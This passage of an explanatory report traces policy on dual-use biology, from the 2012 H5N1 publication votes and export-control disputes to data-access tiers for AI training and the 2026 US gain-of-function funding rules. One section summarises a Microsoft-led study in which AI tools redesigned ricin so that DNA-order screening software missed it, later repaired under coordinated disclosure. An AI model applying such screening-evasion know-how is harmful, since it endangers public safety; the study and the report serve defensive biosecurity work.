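The participants preferred full publication after a delay, to allow time for a review of laboratory safety and a campaign to explain the research to the public. They extended the pause until the safety conditions had been settled. They rejected redaction for these two papers because nobody had a practical way to share the details confidentially with a large, scattered group of scientists. They also noted that both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

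The group was informed but hardly balanced. Most of its members did this kind of research or used its results, and the WHO had asked them to solve the practical problems of access and storage, not to debate the wider social questions. David Fidler, an expert on international law at Indiana University, pointed out to Butler that the meeting had not broken the deadlock, because Keim and the US government's representatives still opposed full publication. On 29 February, however, Fauci announced that the government would ask the board to look at the papers again (Waters, *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*).

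### The votes of 30 March

The board met on the NIH campus on 29 and 30 March, with about 60 officials and nonvoting members looking on. Members first read the revised manuscripts for two hours. They then heard from the investigators, questioning Fouchier for more than two hours, and received a classified briefing. On the second day they deliberated and voted.

All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

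The majority concluded that the revised papers were "not immediately enabling". In their view, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings could improve surveillance and preparedness, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper was immediately and directly enabling. They said his virus spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the strain it came from, which kills people.

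Both sides called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with those who needed them. In its approval, the majority also warned that publication would have to be reconsidered if Fouchier added information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

### What had changed since November

The most widely reported new fact was that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Alberts explained in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) that the virus killed ferrets only when researchers put extremely high doses directly into their airways. Press reports had described the virus as both airborne and lethal, and some readers of the first manuscript had also missed the distinction.

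But NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (November 2012) notes that wild H5N1 is also lethal to ferrets only when researchers introduce it directly. The clarification therefore corrected an exaggeration without showing that Fouchier's virus was milder than the one that had killed 340 people. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said nothing he heard convinced him that it was milder. Keim acknowledged that the experiments had used few ferrets, and that even the 12 members who voted in favour were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. On this point the dissenters seem to have had the stronger argument, or at least the majority had no strong evidence against them.

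The board also saw unpublished data about H5N1 in the wild. Kawaoka said he had been able to explain that viruses then circulating needed very few further changes to spread among ferrets. If so, the natural threat was closer than members had thought. That strengthened the case for alerting the people who monitor birds. It also made secrecy look less valuable, since withholding a paper would not stop the virus from evolving.

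The board also received a classified briefing from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. Keim testified that many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that refusing to publish was very likely to have undesirable political consequences. He told the senators that the briefing greatly affected members' decisions, but admitted that they had to take it largely "on faith". The supporting information was classified at a higher level than the briefing, so a board of academic scientists could not examine the data or the assumptions.

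Finally, partial publication was no longer an option by March. In November, members could choose to publish the conclusions and send the details to approved scientists, but the government had since found no way to share the details with only those scientists. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. According to Scientific American, members realized that they could only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all.

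### Osterholm's complaint

Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to Patterson on 12 April to object to how the NIH had run the meeting. Someone leaked his letter to *Science* and *Nature* within days. He argued that the presentations were one-sided in favour of publication, and he criticised the security briefing. He wrote that the organisers had been less interested in a robust weighing of risks and benefits than in "how to get out of this difficult situation". He also said Fouchier had told the meeting about further work, not in the manuscript, on a virus that was both airborne and deadly. Osterholm expected that work to become the next paper before the board, with all the same problems.

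Patterson disagreed in a point-by-point reply. Keim conceded part of the complaint at the Senate hearing on 26 April, saying the witness list was biased because the main speakers were the investigators, who wanted their work in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who collaborated with them. But he didn't think this had distorted the result, since board members criticise other scientists' work for a living and had ample time to ask hard questions. Fauci conceded less, saying that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know and that Osterholm had not asked for any particular witness beforehand.

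Keim's defence works for the ferret data, which members were qualified to scrutinise, but not for the intelligence briefing, as he more or less admitted. Relman made the related complaint that he had too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed.

Some observers saw a deeper conflict of interest. The NIH had funded the research, ran the board's office, and funded many of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, said that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but that he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". No member said publicly that fear of losing a grant had changed a vote.

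### Publication and the end of the pause

Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, announced that he and Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, agreed with the board. The statement is dated 19 April, though Akst, in *Publish H5N1 Papers Says US Govt*, gave the date as 20 April. Collins said the information had clear value for preparedness and did not appear to enable direct misuse. He also mentioned a new federal policy on dual-use research, which the government had released on the first day of the March meeting.

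*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. Fouchier's did not appear until June, because *Science* wanted further peer review and the Dutch government was considering whether its export controls applied.

The pause outlasted the dispute over the papers. The researchers had announced it for 60 days but didn't lift it until January 2013, about a year later. The delay suggests that rules for future experiments were harder to agree on than what to do with the two papers.

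### New evidence, a failed mechanism or pressure?

The board publicly attributed its reversal to new evidence. In a short statement after the vote, NSABB (2012) said the additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". This explanation has some merit. Members knew more in March than in November about the ferrets and about the virus in the wild, and it was their job to take that information into account.

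Kawaoka's paper suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. Every member wanted to restrict that paper in November and to publish it in full in March. Yet the main reason for regarding it as safer was that he had used a milder virus, which was already true in November. Members may have better understood by March how much this mattered, but the danger of the virus had not changed. Their views had changed more on the benefits of publishing and the harm of refusing to publish.

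The failure to build a sharing mechanism explains more of the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member and geneticist at the University of Florida, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take the job. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the NIH should never have funded the research, told Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the decision was practical, since much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

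It is harder to tell how much pressure influenced the board. The briefing stressed the political consequences of withholding the papers, and the agency that had paid for the research chose most of the witnesses. But some of those consequences were legitimate public health concerns. If Indonesia had responded to a redaction by no longer sharing virus samples, the world would have been worse at detecting a pandemic, and a board weighing risks and benefits should consider that. Members could not check how likely this was, and they accepted the judgement of officials whose government had an awkward problem to solve. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the members trusted that judgement or yielded to pressure.

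The most likely explanation is that, without a mechanism for controlled access, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and that the new evidence and the briefing persuaded most members to favour publishing everything. This fits what Keim and several other board members said in May, that they would still have preferred to publish the H5N1 papers with controlled access to some of the data.

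## Can dangerous findings be shared with some researchers and withheld from the rest?

*Nature* and *Science* had made controlled access a condition of redacting the H5N1 papers from the start, and several NSABB members still wanted it in May 2012. Butler reported that the journals agreed in principle to redact the papers on that condition. They had been on track to publish partial versions that March, according to *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012).

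The condition made sense given the editors' 2003 pledge on reproducibility, because outsiders could not test a redacted paper's result without the missing methods. If some scientists could get those methods privately, they could check the result, and health officials could look for the mutations in wild birds.

HHS explored a limited-access scheme but rejected it as infeasible for these two papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Somebody would have had to decide which findings qualified, store them, vet applicants for years and punish anyone who passed the details on. Enforcing that ban would be especially difficult in science, because researchers publish work that builds on what they have read. A flu researcher who used the withheld mutations in a new experiment could hardly describe it without revealing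 them.

*Nature* decided in 2012 that it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Campbell, its editor, later asked how information sent to a university or a public health laboratory could possibly stay confidential. But the editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing such findings with people who needed to know them. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might overcome the practical problems, since the government already vetted scientists who handled select agents, but money alone would not have removed the legal problems.

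### Classify it or leave it open

The main American policy on research secrecy is the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, which the Fink committee had cited. President Reagan issued the directive when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science for military use. A study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the problem.

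The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Such results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the information, and the funding agency should consider whether classification is needed before it awards the money. The directive allows other restrictions only where a statute provides for them. After the attacks of September 2001, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the policy remained in effect (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, 2001).

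Corson's committee had described a small grey area between open and classified research, where controls lighter than classification might be appropriate. The Reagan administration did not adopt this idea, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The H5N1 papers belonged roughly in this grey area. The board wanted the details kept from the public but available to flu researchers in many countries, and NSDD-189 has no category for that.

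Classification would have been a poor substitute. Under a 2009 executive order, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order also excludes basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The NIH had paid for the flu research, so officials might have argued that they could classify it, but Fouchier worked in Rotterdam and had already announced his main result. Classifying the paper would also have kept it from most of the foreign scientists and health officials it was supposed to help.

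The government could ask for redaction but not order it. Collins told the NSABB that, according to legal advice, it had no authority to redact manuscripts.

The Freedom of Information Act posed a further problem for any archive run by a federal agency. Under the act, an agency must release records that the public requests unless one of nine exemptions applies. Classified records are exempt, but the act covers unclassified information that an agency holds, even if someone else owns it. A government archive of redacted flu data might therefore have had to release the data to anyone who asked, unless another exemption applied. Details that stayed with the researchers would have been safer from disclosure, because the act does not require an agency to collect data from researchers to answer a request.

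Michael Imperiale and David Relman, who had voted on opposite sides over Fouchier's paper, later wrote a paper together for the National Academies that argued for reviving the grey area. They said some life-sciences research belonged there and might need restrictions. Imperiale suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information instead of releasing it to everyone at once. Other participants at the Academies' workshop replied that many countries now fund and publish such research, so American restraint would achieve less than it might have in 1985. They preferred to work on countermeasures. Their objection seems strongest against permanent secrecy, since even a short delay can help if somebody uses it to prepare a defence.

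### Export control and the Dutch licence

Export-control laws limit the international transfer of technology that could be used as a weapon or to make one. They cover information as well as equipment, but the American rules exempt fundamental research. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the exemption lasts only as long as scientists share their results openly.

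Fouchier and Kawaoka therefore lost the exemption by agreeing to hold back details. Before the NSABB met in March 2012, officials had to obtain special licences from the US and Dutch governments so that foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised manuscripts. The experts saw only paper copies, which they had to return.

A scientist who posts an unclassified result online generally escapes the Commerce Department's export rules, however dangerous the result may be, but one who withholds it may need a licence to discuss it with a foreigner. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the Academies, pointed out that the sensitivity of the information does not decide whether the rules apply. They warned that stricter controls might push researchers to publish quickly and avoid a security review. Research also loses its exemption from the rules if the government requires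 a national security review of the manuscript.

The controls also restrict people whom a public health scheme needs to reach. Sharing controlled information with a foreign national counts as an export even if both people work in the same American laboratory, while conversations between US citizens inside the country are exempt. The government could therefore have distributed the flu data most easily to Americans, while officials in the countries where H5N1 was killing people would have needed licences.

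Congress could rewrite these laws, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press limits how far it can go. Strosnider and Hindin said that extending export controls to privately generated research could lead to constitutional challenges. The government had won the earlier cases over its military export rules, though sometimes narrowly. HHS also had no power over journals, as became clear in 2005 with the paper on the milk supply.

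The Dutch government tried to stop Fouchier's paper at an earlier stage. In April 2012, after the NSABB had approved publication and the United States had lifted its restrictions, the Netherlands kept its own in place. Fouchier said he had not sent his revised paper to *Science* because of export controls. He explained that once he formally submitted it, the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this. He and his lawyers considered the work basic scientific research, which the regulations exempted.

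Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it in late April. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court, arguing that he had never needed one. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, reading the exemption for basic research narrowly. An appeals court set that ruling aside in July 2015, but only because the centre already had its licence and so no longer had a sufficient interest in the case. The courts therefore never settled whether a European scientist needs the state's permission to send such a paper to a foreign journal.

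### A toxin published without its sequence

While that case was going on, two American scientists withheld a finding without any system for sharing it. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported a botulinum toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They had found it in bacteria from a baby with botulism, a paralyzing disease caused by the toxin. They believed it was a new type and that existing antitoxins did not work well against it.

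The researchers described the discovery but, with the journal's agreement, left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which might have helped someone make a poison for which doctors had no good treatment. They planned to release the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed. This rule was clearer than any set for the H5N1 papers because it tied secrecy to a specific gap in medical defences.

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin against one of them neutralised it. That removed the main reason for secrecy, and the sequence is now public.

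The withholding was reasonable given what the authors believed in 2013. But their belief rested on one laboratory's work, and other scientists needed the toxin or its sequence to check it, so withholding them made it harder to discover that the secrecy was unnecessary. Promptly giving the material to a few independent laboratories could have reduced this problem without publishing anything.

### The Microsoft study and its gatekeeper

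A scheme roughly like this appeared in October 2025, when *Science* published a Microsoft-led study on screening DNA orders. Scientists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with known hazards, such as toxin genes, and flags suspicious matches.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington, to see whether AI could get around this software. They used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed the screening, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. When Horvitz presented the work at a meeting in October 2023, a biosecurity official from the National Security Council advised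 him not to distribute the paper.

The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who discover a flaw often keep it confidential until the software's makers have repaired it. They spent ten months working privately with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations on tests and repairs, and tried to publish only after the repaired software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences.

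*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had kept it vague to prevent hostile people from reproducing the work. The editors had left the same conflict between reproducibility and security unresolved in 2003. The journal accepted a later version after the team arranged for qualified researchers to obtain the missing material.

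Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A researcher who wants access must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

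Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for storage and review indefinitely. The company believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

This answers most of the questions Campbell raised about who would hold the data and who would decide on access. A private holder also avoids much of the freedom-of-information problem, since the American law applies to records held by federal agencies. Export controls are harder to avoid because data that remain restricted may not qualify for the exemption for published research. A foreign applicant could therefore still need a licence if the material is on a control list. If a recipient breaks a promise of non-disclosure, IBBIS has grounds for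 complaint but can't undo the leak.

The H5N1 papers would also have been a harder test of controlled access. Microsoft's team had about two years to prepare, and the companies that most needed the details were already working with it. The flu papers had a large international readership, and some of the countries that supplied virus samples regarded redaction as a breach of trust. IBBIS has shown that a journal will accept controlled access when the authors build it in advance. It is unclear whether this would work for a finding that hundreds of laboratories urgently want.

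Laboratory tests suggest that the original danger may have been smaller than it looked. The Microsoft-led study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knew how many of the redesigned toxins would be poisonous. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann et al., 2025) tested the approach with harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. The AI tools produced proteins whose predicted structures resembled the originals, but these did not necessarily keep the originals' activity. The researchers concluded that current tools could not reliably redesign a protein to escape screening and still work. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money.

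The repairs still matter despite these results, because the tools will probably improve and an attacker might need only one working design. But the results do support the provision for releasing material later. With both the botulinum toxin and the redesigned proteins, the people who restricted access had to act before anyone had properly measured the danger, and later tests were more reassuring than the first reports.

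Some protein designers reject biosecurity as a reason for secrecy, and argue that funders, publishers and policy-makers should discourage scientists from using it as an excuse to keep new methods to themselves. They would put the controls on DNA manufacturers instead. Manufacturers would screen every order and record every sequence they made, with encryption to protect trade secrets. Investigators could search the records only in an emergency, such as to trace the source of a new biological threat. Knowing that the records existed might also deter misuse.

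The proposal leaves useful methods open to everyone and does not depend on screening software recognising every dangerous design. But records are more useful for tracing an attack than for preventing one, and they work only if nearly all manufacturers keep them. The proposal also does not settle what to do about a newly discovered flaw in the screening. Horvitz's team could have followed the principle of openness and published at once, but anyone who read the paper before the companies repaired their software would have known how to exploit the flaw.

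### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes restricting some biological data before anyone can use them to train an AI model. It defines five "biosecurity data levels" according to what a model could learn from the data. Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
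|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to all |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users must prove their identity |
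| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would bring their code to the system, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. Training a large AI model in one would require far more computing power, and the proposal asks Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

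The case for controlling data depends on whether models need the data, and some early evidence suggests that they do. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, which learns from genomes much as a chatbot learns from text, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. It was poor at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect people.

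Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not been trained on and which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. This strengthens the evidence that the data matter. It also shows why leaving the data out is a weak safeguard when a model is freely available, because anyone with the missing data and enough skill can restore some of the ability.

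The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, so the viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. That makes the scheme more practical, since nobody can recall files that other researchers have copied. But its value then depends on whether models can learn something important from new data that they cannot learn from the old. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be true of data from experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because such links are hard to predict from sequences alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such experiments, and they write that the framework will need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences.

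The proposal is designed to avoid some weaknesses of the earlier biological rules. It criticises dual-use policies for asking scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" and calls instead for specific lists of virus families, data types and quantities. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, so that the agency funding the research would not also regulate it. Scientists would have a guaranteed timetable for decisions and a right of appeal. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing does the most good.

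The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with federal grants, so they would require an act of Congress. Such a law could be consistent with NSDD-189, which allows restrictions that a statute provides for. It might still face a First Amendment challenge, since it would limit what private scientists could do with data they had produced. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or laboratories abroad could publish the same kinds of data.

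## How did US rules move from publications to research funding, and did they work?

Bloomfield's group wants a law that would bind every laboratory. The federal government has so far relied mostly on the conditions it attaches to its own grants, which are weaker than such a law. Officials turned to funding after they learned in the H5N1 dispute how little they could do about a finished manuscript.

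Between March 2012 and July 2026, the US government issued five policies that regulated research through its funding, and it twice paused funding while it developed new rules.

| Measure | What triggered it | Who reviewed | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal policy, March 2012 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, combined with one of seven types of experiment | The funding agency | A plan to reduce the risk, a request for redaction, classification, or loss of funding |
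| Institutional policy, September 2014 | The same two lists | A committee at the research institution, then the funding agency | A plan to reduce the risk, or loss of funding |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The funding agency | No funding until the government had set up a review process |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | A panel at HHS | Funding, funding with conditions, or refusal |
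| DURC and enhanced-pathogen policy, May 2024 | A longer list of agents with nine outcomes, or an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, plus the department for enhanced pathogens | A plan to reduce the risk, or refusal |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | The funding agency | An end to funding in certain foreign countries, and suspension elsewhere |
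| Current policy, July 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | The institution, the funding agency and a new review body | A ban, or permission after review for borderline work |

### From listed agents to expected results

The 2012 policy required agencies to review the research they already funded for projects that met both tests. If a project counted as DURC, the agency and the researcher worked out how to reduce the risk.

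A list of agents is easy to apply because a laboratory knows whether it holds anthrax bacteria. But the 15 entries left out many agents, including the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Mousepox was also missing, so the Australian experiment would not have required review.

The 2014 institutional policy moved the first review to universities and other research institutions. A scientist working with a listed agent reported to a local committee, which assessed the project and sent the funding agency a plan for managing the risk. This was close to the local review the Fink committee had wanted, except that hard cases went to the funder instead of a national panel. The funder was judging research it had already chosen to support, the same conflict of interest critics had seen in the NIH's handling of the H5N1 papers.

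A month later, the White House paused funding for a class of experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) attributes the pause to the continuing argument over the H5N1 studies and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories. The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it thought the pause covered.

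Funding took more than three years to resume. In January 2017 the White House science office described how a department should review such research, and in December HHS adopted a procedure for its agencies, including the NIH. Both documents are known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". What triggered review was now the expected result of the experiment, as judged by experts, rather than a list of agents. The reviewers worked at the department, one level above the agency that wanted to fund the research. HHS was the only part of the government to develop and release such a procedure.

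The most heated argument about these triggers concerned a study that the NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a US non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. Researchers altered a bat coronavirus with material from related viruses, and the resulting viruses could infect human cells. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO covered the project. Critics thought that both did. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible.

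Both sides were applying the same rules to the same facts. If a review begins only when someone expects an "enhancement", much depends on what the new virus is compared with, and the people making that comparison usually want the project to go ahead. The dispute became much angrier after 2020 because of suspicions that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. A House subcommittee's majority concluded in December 2024 that it probably had, while the minority held that a natural origin was also still plausible.

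In early 2023 the NSABB recommended extending DURC review beyond the short list of agents. It also recommended that the review of enhanced pathogens include work that starts with a fairly harmless microbe but might produce a dangerous one. The board proposed removing exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance as well.

The 2024 policy adopted part of this advice. It combined the DURC and P3CO rules into one system with two categories. The DURC category kept its list but expanded it to include every select agent. The second category covered any pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome existing immunity, "regardless of its progenitor agent". COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy "vastly expands" what needs review and puts heavy new burdens on researchers and local committees.

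Institutions spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but hardly operated. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, ordering the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy on 7 May, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts, and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH said it would end support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research at least until the new policy took effect.

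The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July, more than ten months late.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The current policy bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two criteria. The research must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes in a biological agent. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in admissions that impairs the health system, or serious trade losses in agriculture.

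Most of the outcomes go back to the Fink Report.

| Fink Report's experiments of concern (2004) | Outcomes in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of an immunisation |
| Making a microbe resistant to useful drugs | Conferring resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping an agent evade detection |
| Helping a pathogen escape detection | Included in the outcome above |
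| Making a pathogen cause worse disease, or a harmless microbe cause disease | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
| Helping a pathogen spread | Increasing an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Changing which species a pathogen can infect | Altering the species or tissues an agent can infect |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate entry, though "stability" and "disseminate" cover some of it |
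| No equivalent | Making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent |

The seven outcomes also closely match the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy, so the main changes are in other parts of the policy. The 2012 rules applied to 15 agents, while the new ones apply to any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can cause harm. The U.S. government calls this a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The Fink committee wanted scientists to discuss such experiments before anyone did them, but the 2026 policy uses much the same list to decide what research the government will not fund.

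Official opinion has moved far since 2005, when the NSABB voted unanimously to publish the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, reads the final outcome on the list as a ban on funding any such experiment today. A footnote also adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life.

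Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with serious consequences, belongs to a second category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund it only after outside review. A project's category determines whether it faces a ban or a delay, but the policy sets no numerical threshold between the two. Suppose experts give an experiment a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible. That might well be a "non-trivial" likelihood, which is how the policy defines having a potential, but the policy does not define "substantial risk," the standard for a ban. Two reviewers could agree on the 5 percent estimate and still disagree about whether an agency could legally fund the project.

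The policy's wording is also confusing. A scientist with a borderline project must submit a risk mitigation plan, and the policy's definition of such a plan excludes any plan for carrying out "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. But another part of the policy permits that research after review. Most likely, the plan must change the experiment until it no longer risks a prohibited result, but agencies will have to confirm this.

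The ban is also not absolute. A footnote to the definition tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm, and the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

### The review body and the penalties

A scientist who applies for federal money must decide whether the project falls into either category and confirm the answer in writing. If the project might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts do a first analysis of its risks and benefits before they submit the proposal. If the agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and the risk mitigation plan.

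The file then goes to a new independent third-party review body. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when research is critical to national security, it can use a faster procedure of 30 days or less, provided that the benefits exceed the risks.

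This arrangement is stronger than the NSABB's because the review comes before the experiment, and an agency cannot fund a borderline project without it. The body is called independent, but the funding agencies set it up, it includes government officials, and it makes a recommendation that the agency then uses in its own decision. Its independence will depend on who appoints the members and whether agencies ever overrule them.

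The body may also randomly check up to 25 percent of the proposals whose applicants answered "no". This addresses criticism since 2007 that earlier rules depended too heavily on scientists to report themselves.

Penalties go beyond the loss of grants. Anyone who accepts federal money for life-sciences research must agree that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. That clause refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements. The government may also hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its scientists.

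A scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. This is hard on researchers like those in the mousepox case, who did not foresee their result. The rule gives scientists good reason to watch their results closely and report early, but also a reason to avoid working on pathogens altogether, as some critics fear.

The policy has only a few sentences on publication. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for papers on potential dangerous gain-of-function research. If a journal asks authors to identify such work in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions and any conditions their funding placed on the information. Those conditions may matter more than the request to journals. A risk mitigation plan can include early disclosure to a publisher and limits on sharing information. The government can now settle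 such terms before it funds the research, which it could not do with the H5N1 papers because they were already finished.

### Research on computers

The earlier rules mostly covered agents in a laboratory. The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to watch for computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

The 2026 policy is more explicit about computational research but still permissive. If a scientist designs an organism on a computer and then proposes to make it, the usual rules apply to the proposal. The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even building software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to follow developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence.

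Exempting computer-only work makes sense for preventing accidents, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but it makes less sense for preventing misuse. A good design for a dangerous virus would clearly be an information hazard, which reviewers may count as a harm under the same policy. Yet a federally funded team could create and publish such a design without the review body's approval, provided that nobody proposed to build the virus. The policy gives no reason for the exemption. The government may have decided that current design tools are not yet good enough to justify controls, and the laboratory tests on redesigned proteins give that view some support.

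### Supporters, critics and missing guidance

HHS praised the policy, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended it in the *Wall Street Journal*. He compared it to the care that Enrico Fermi took in 1942 before starting the first nuclear chain reaction. According to Bhattacharya, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up Chicago was zero.

Nobody can calculate whether the benefits of altering a virus exceed the risks. Even the rate at which pathogens escape from laboratories is poorly known, because reporting rules differ, some accidents are never reported outside the institution, and no single body collects the reports. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who doubt that any assessment could reliably show whether the risks of this work exceed its benefits, and others who answer that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data.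 The policy would be easier to trust if its defenders admitted that reviewers will be relying on judgement.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) called the policy's definitions broad, its penalties high and its distinction between dangerous and "potential" research ambiguous. It warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

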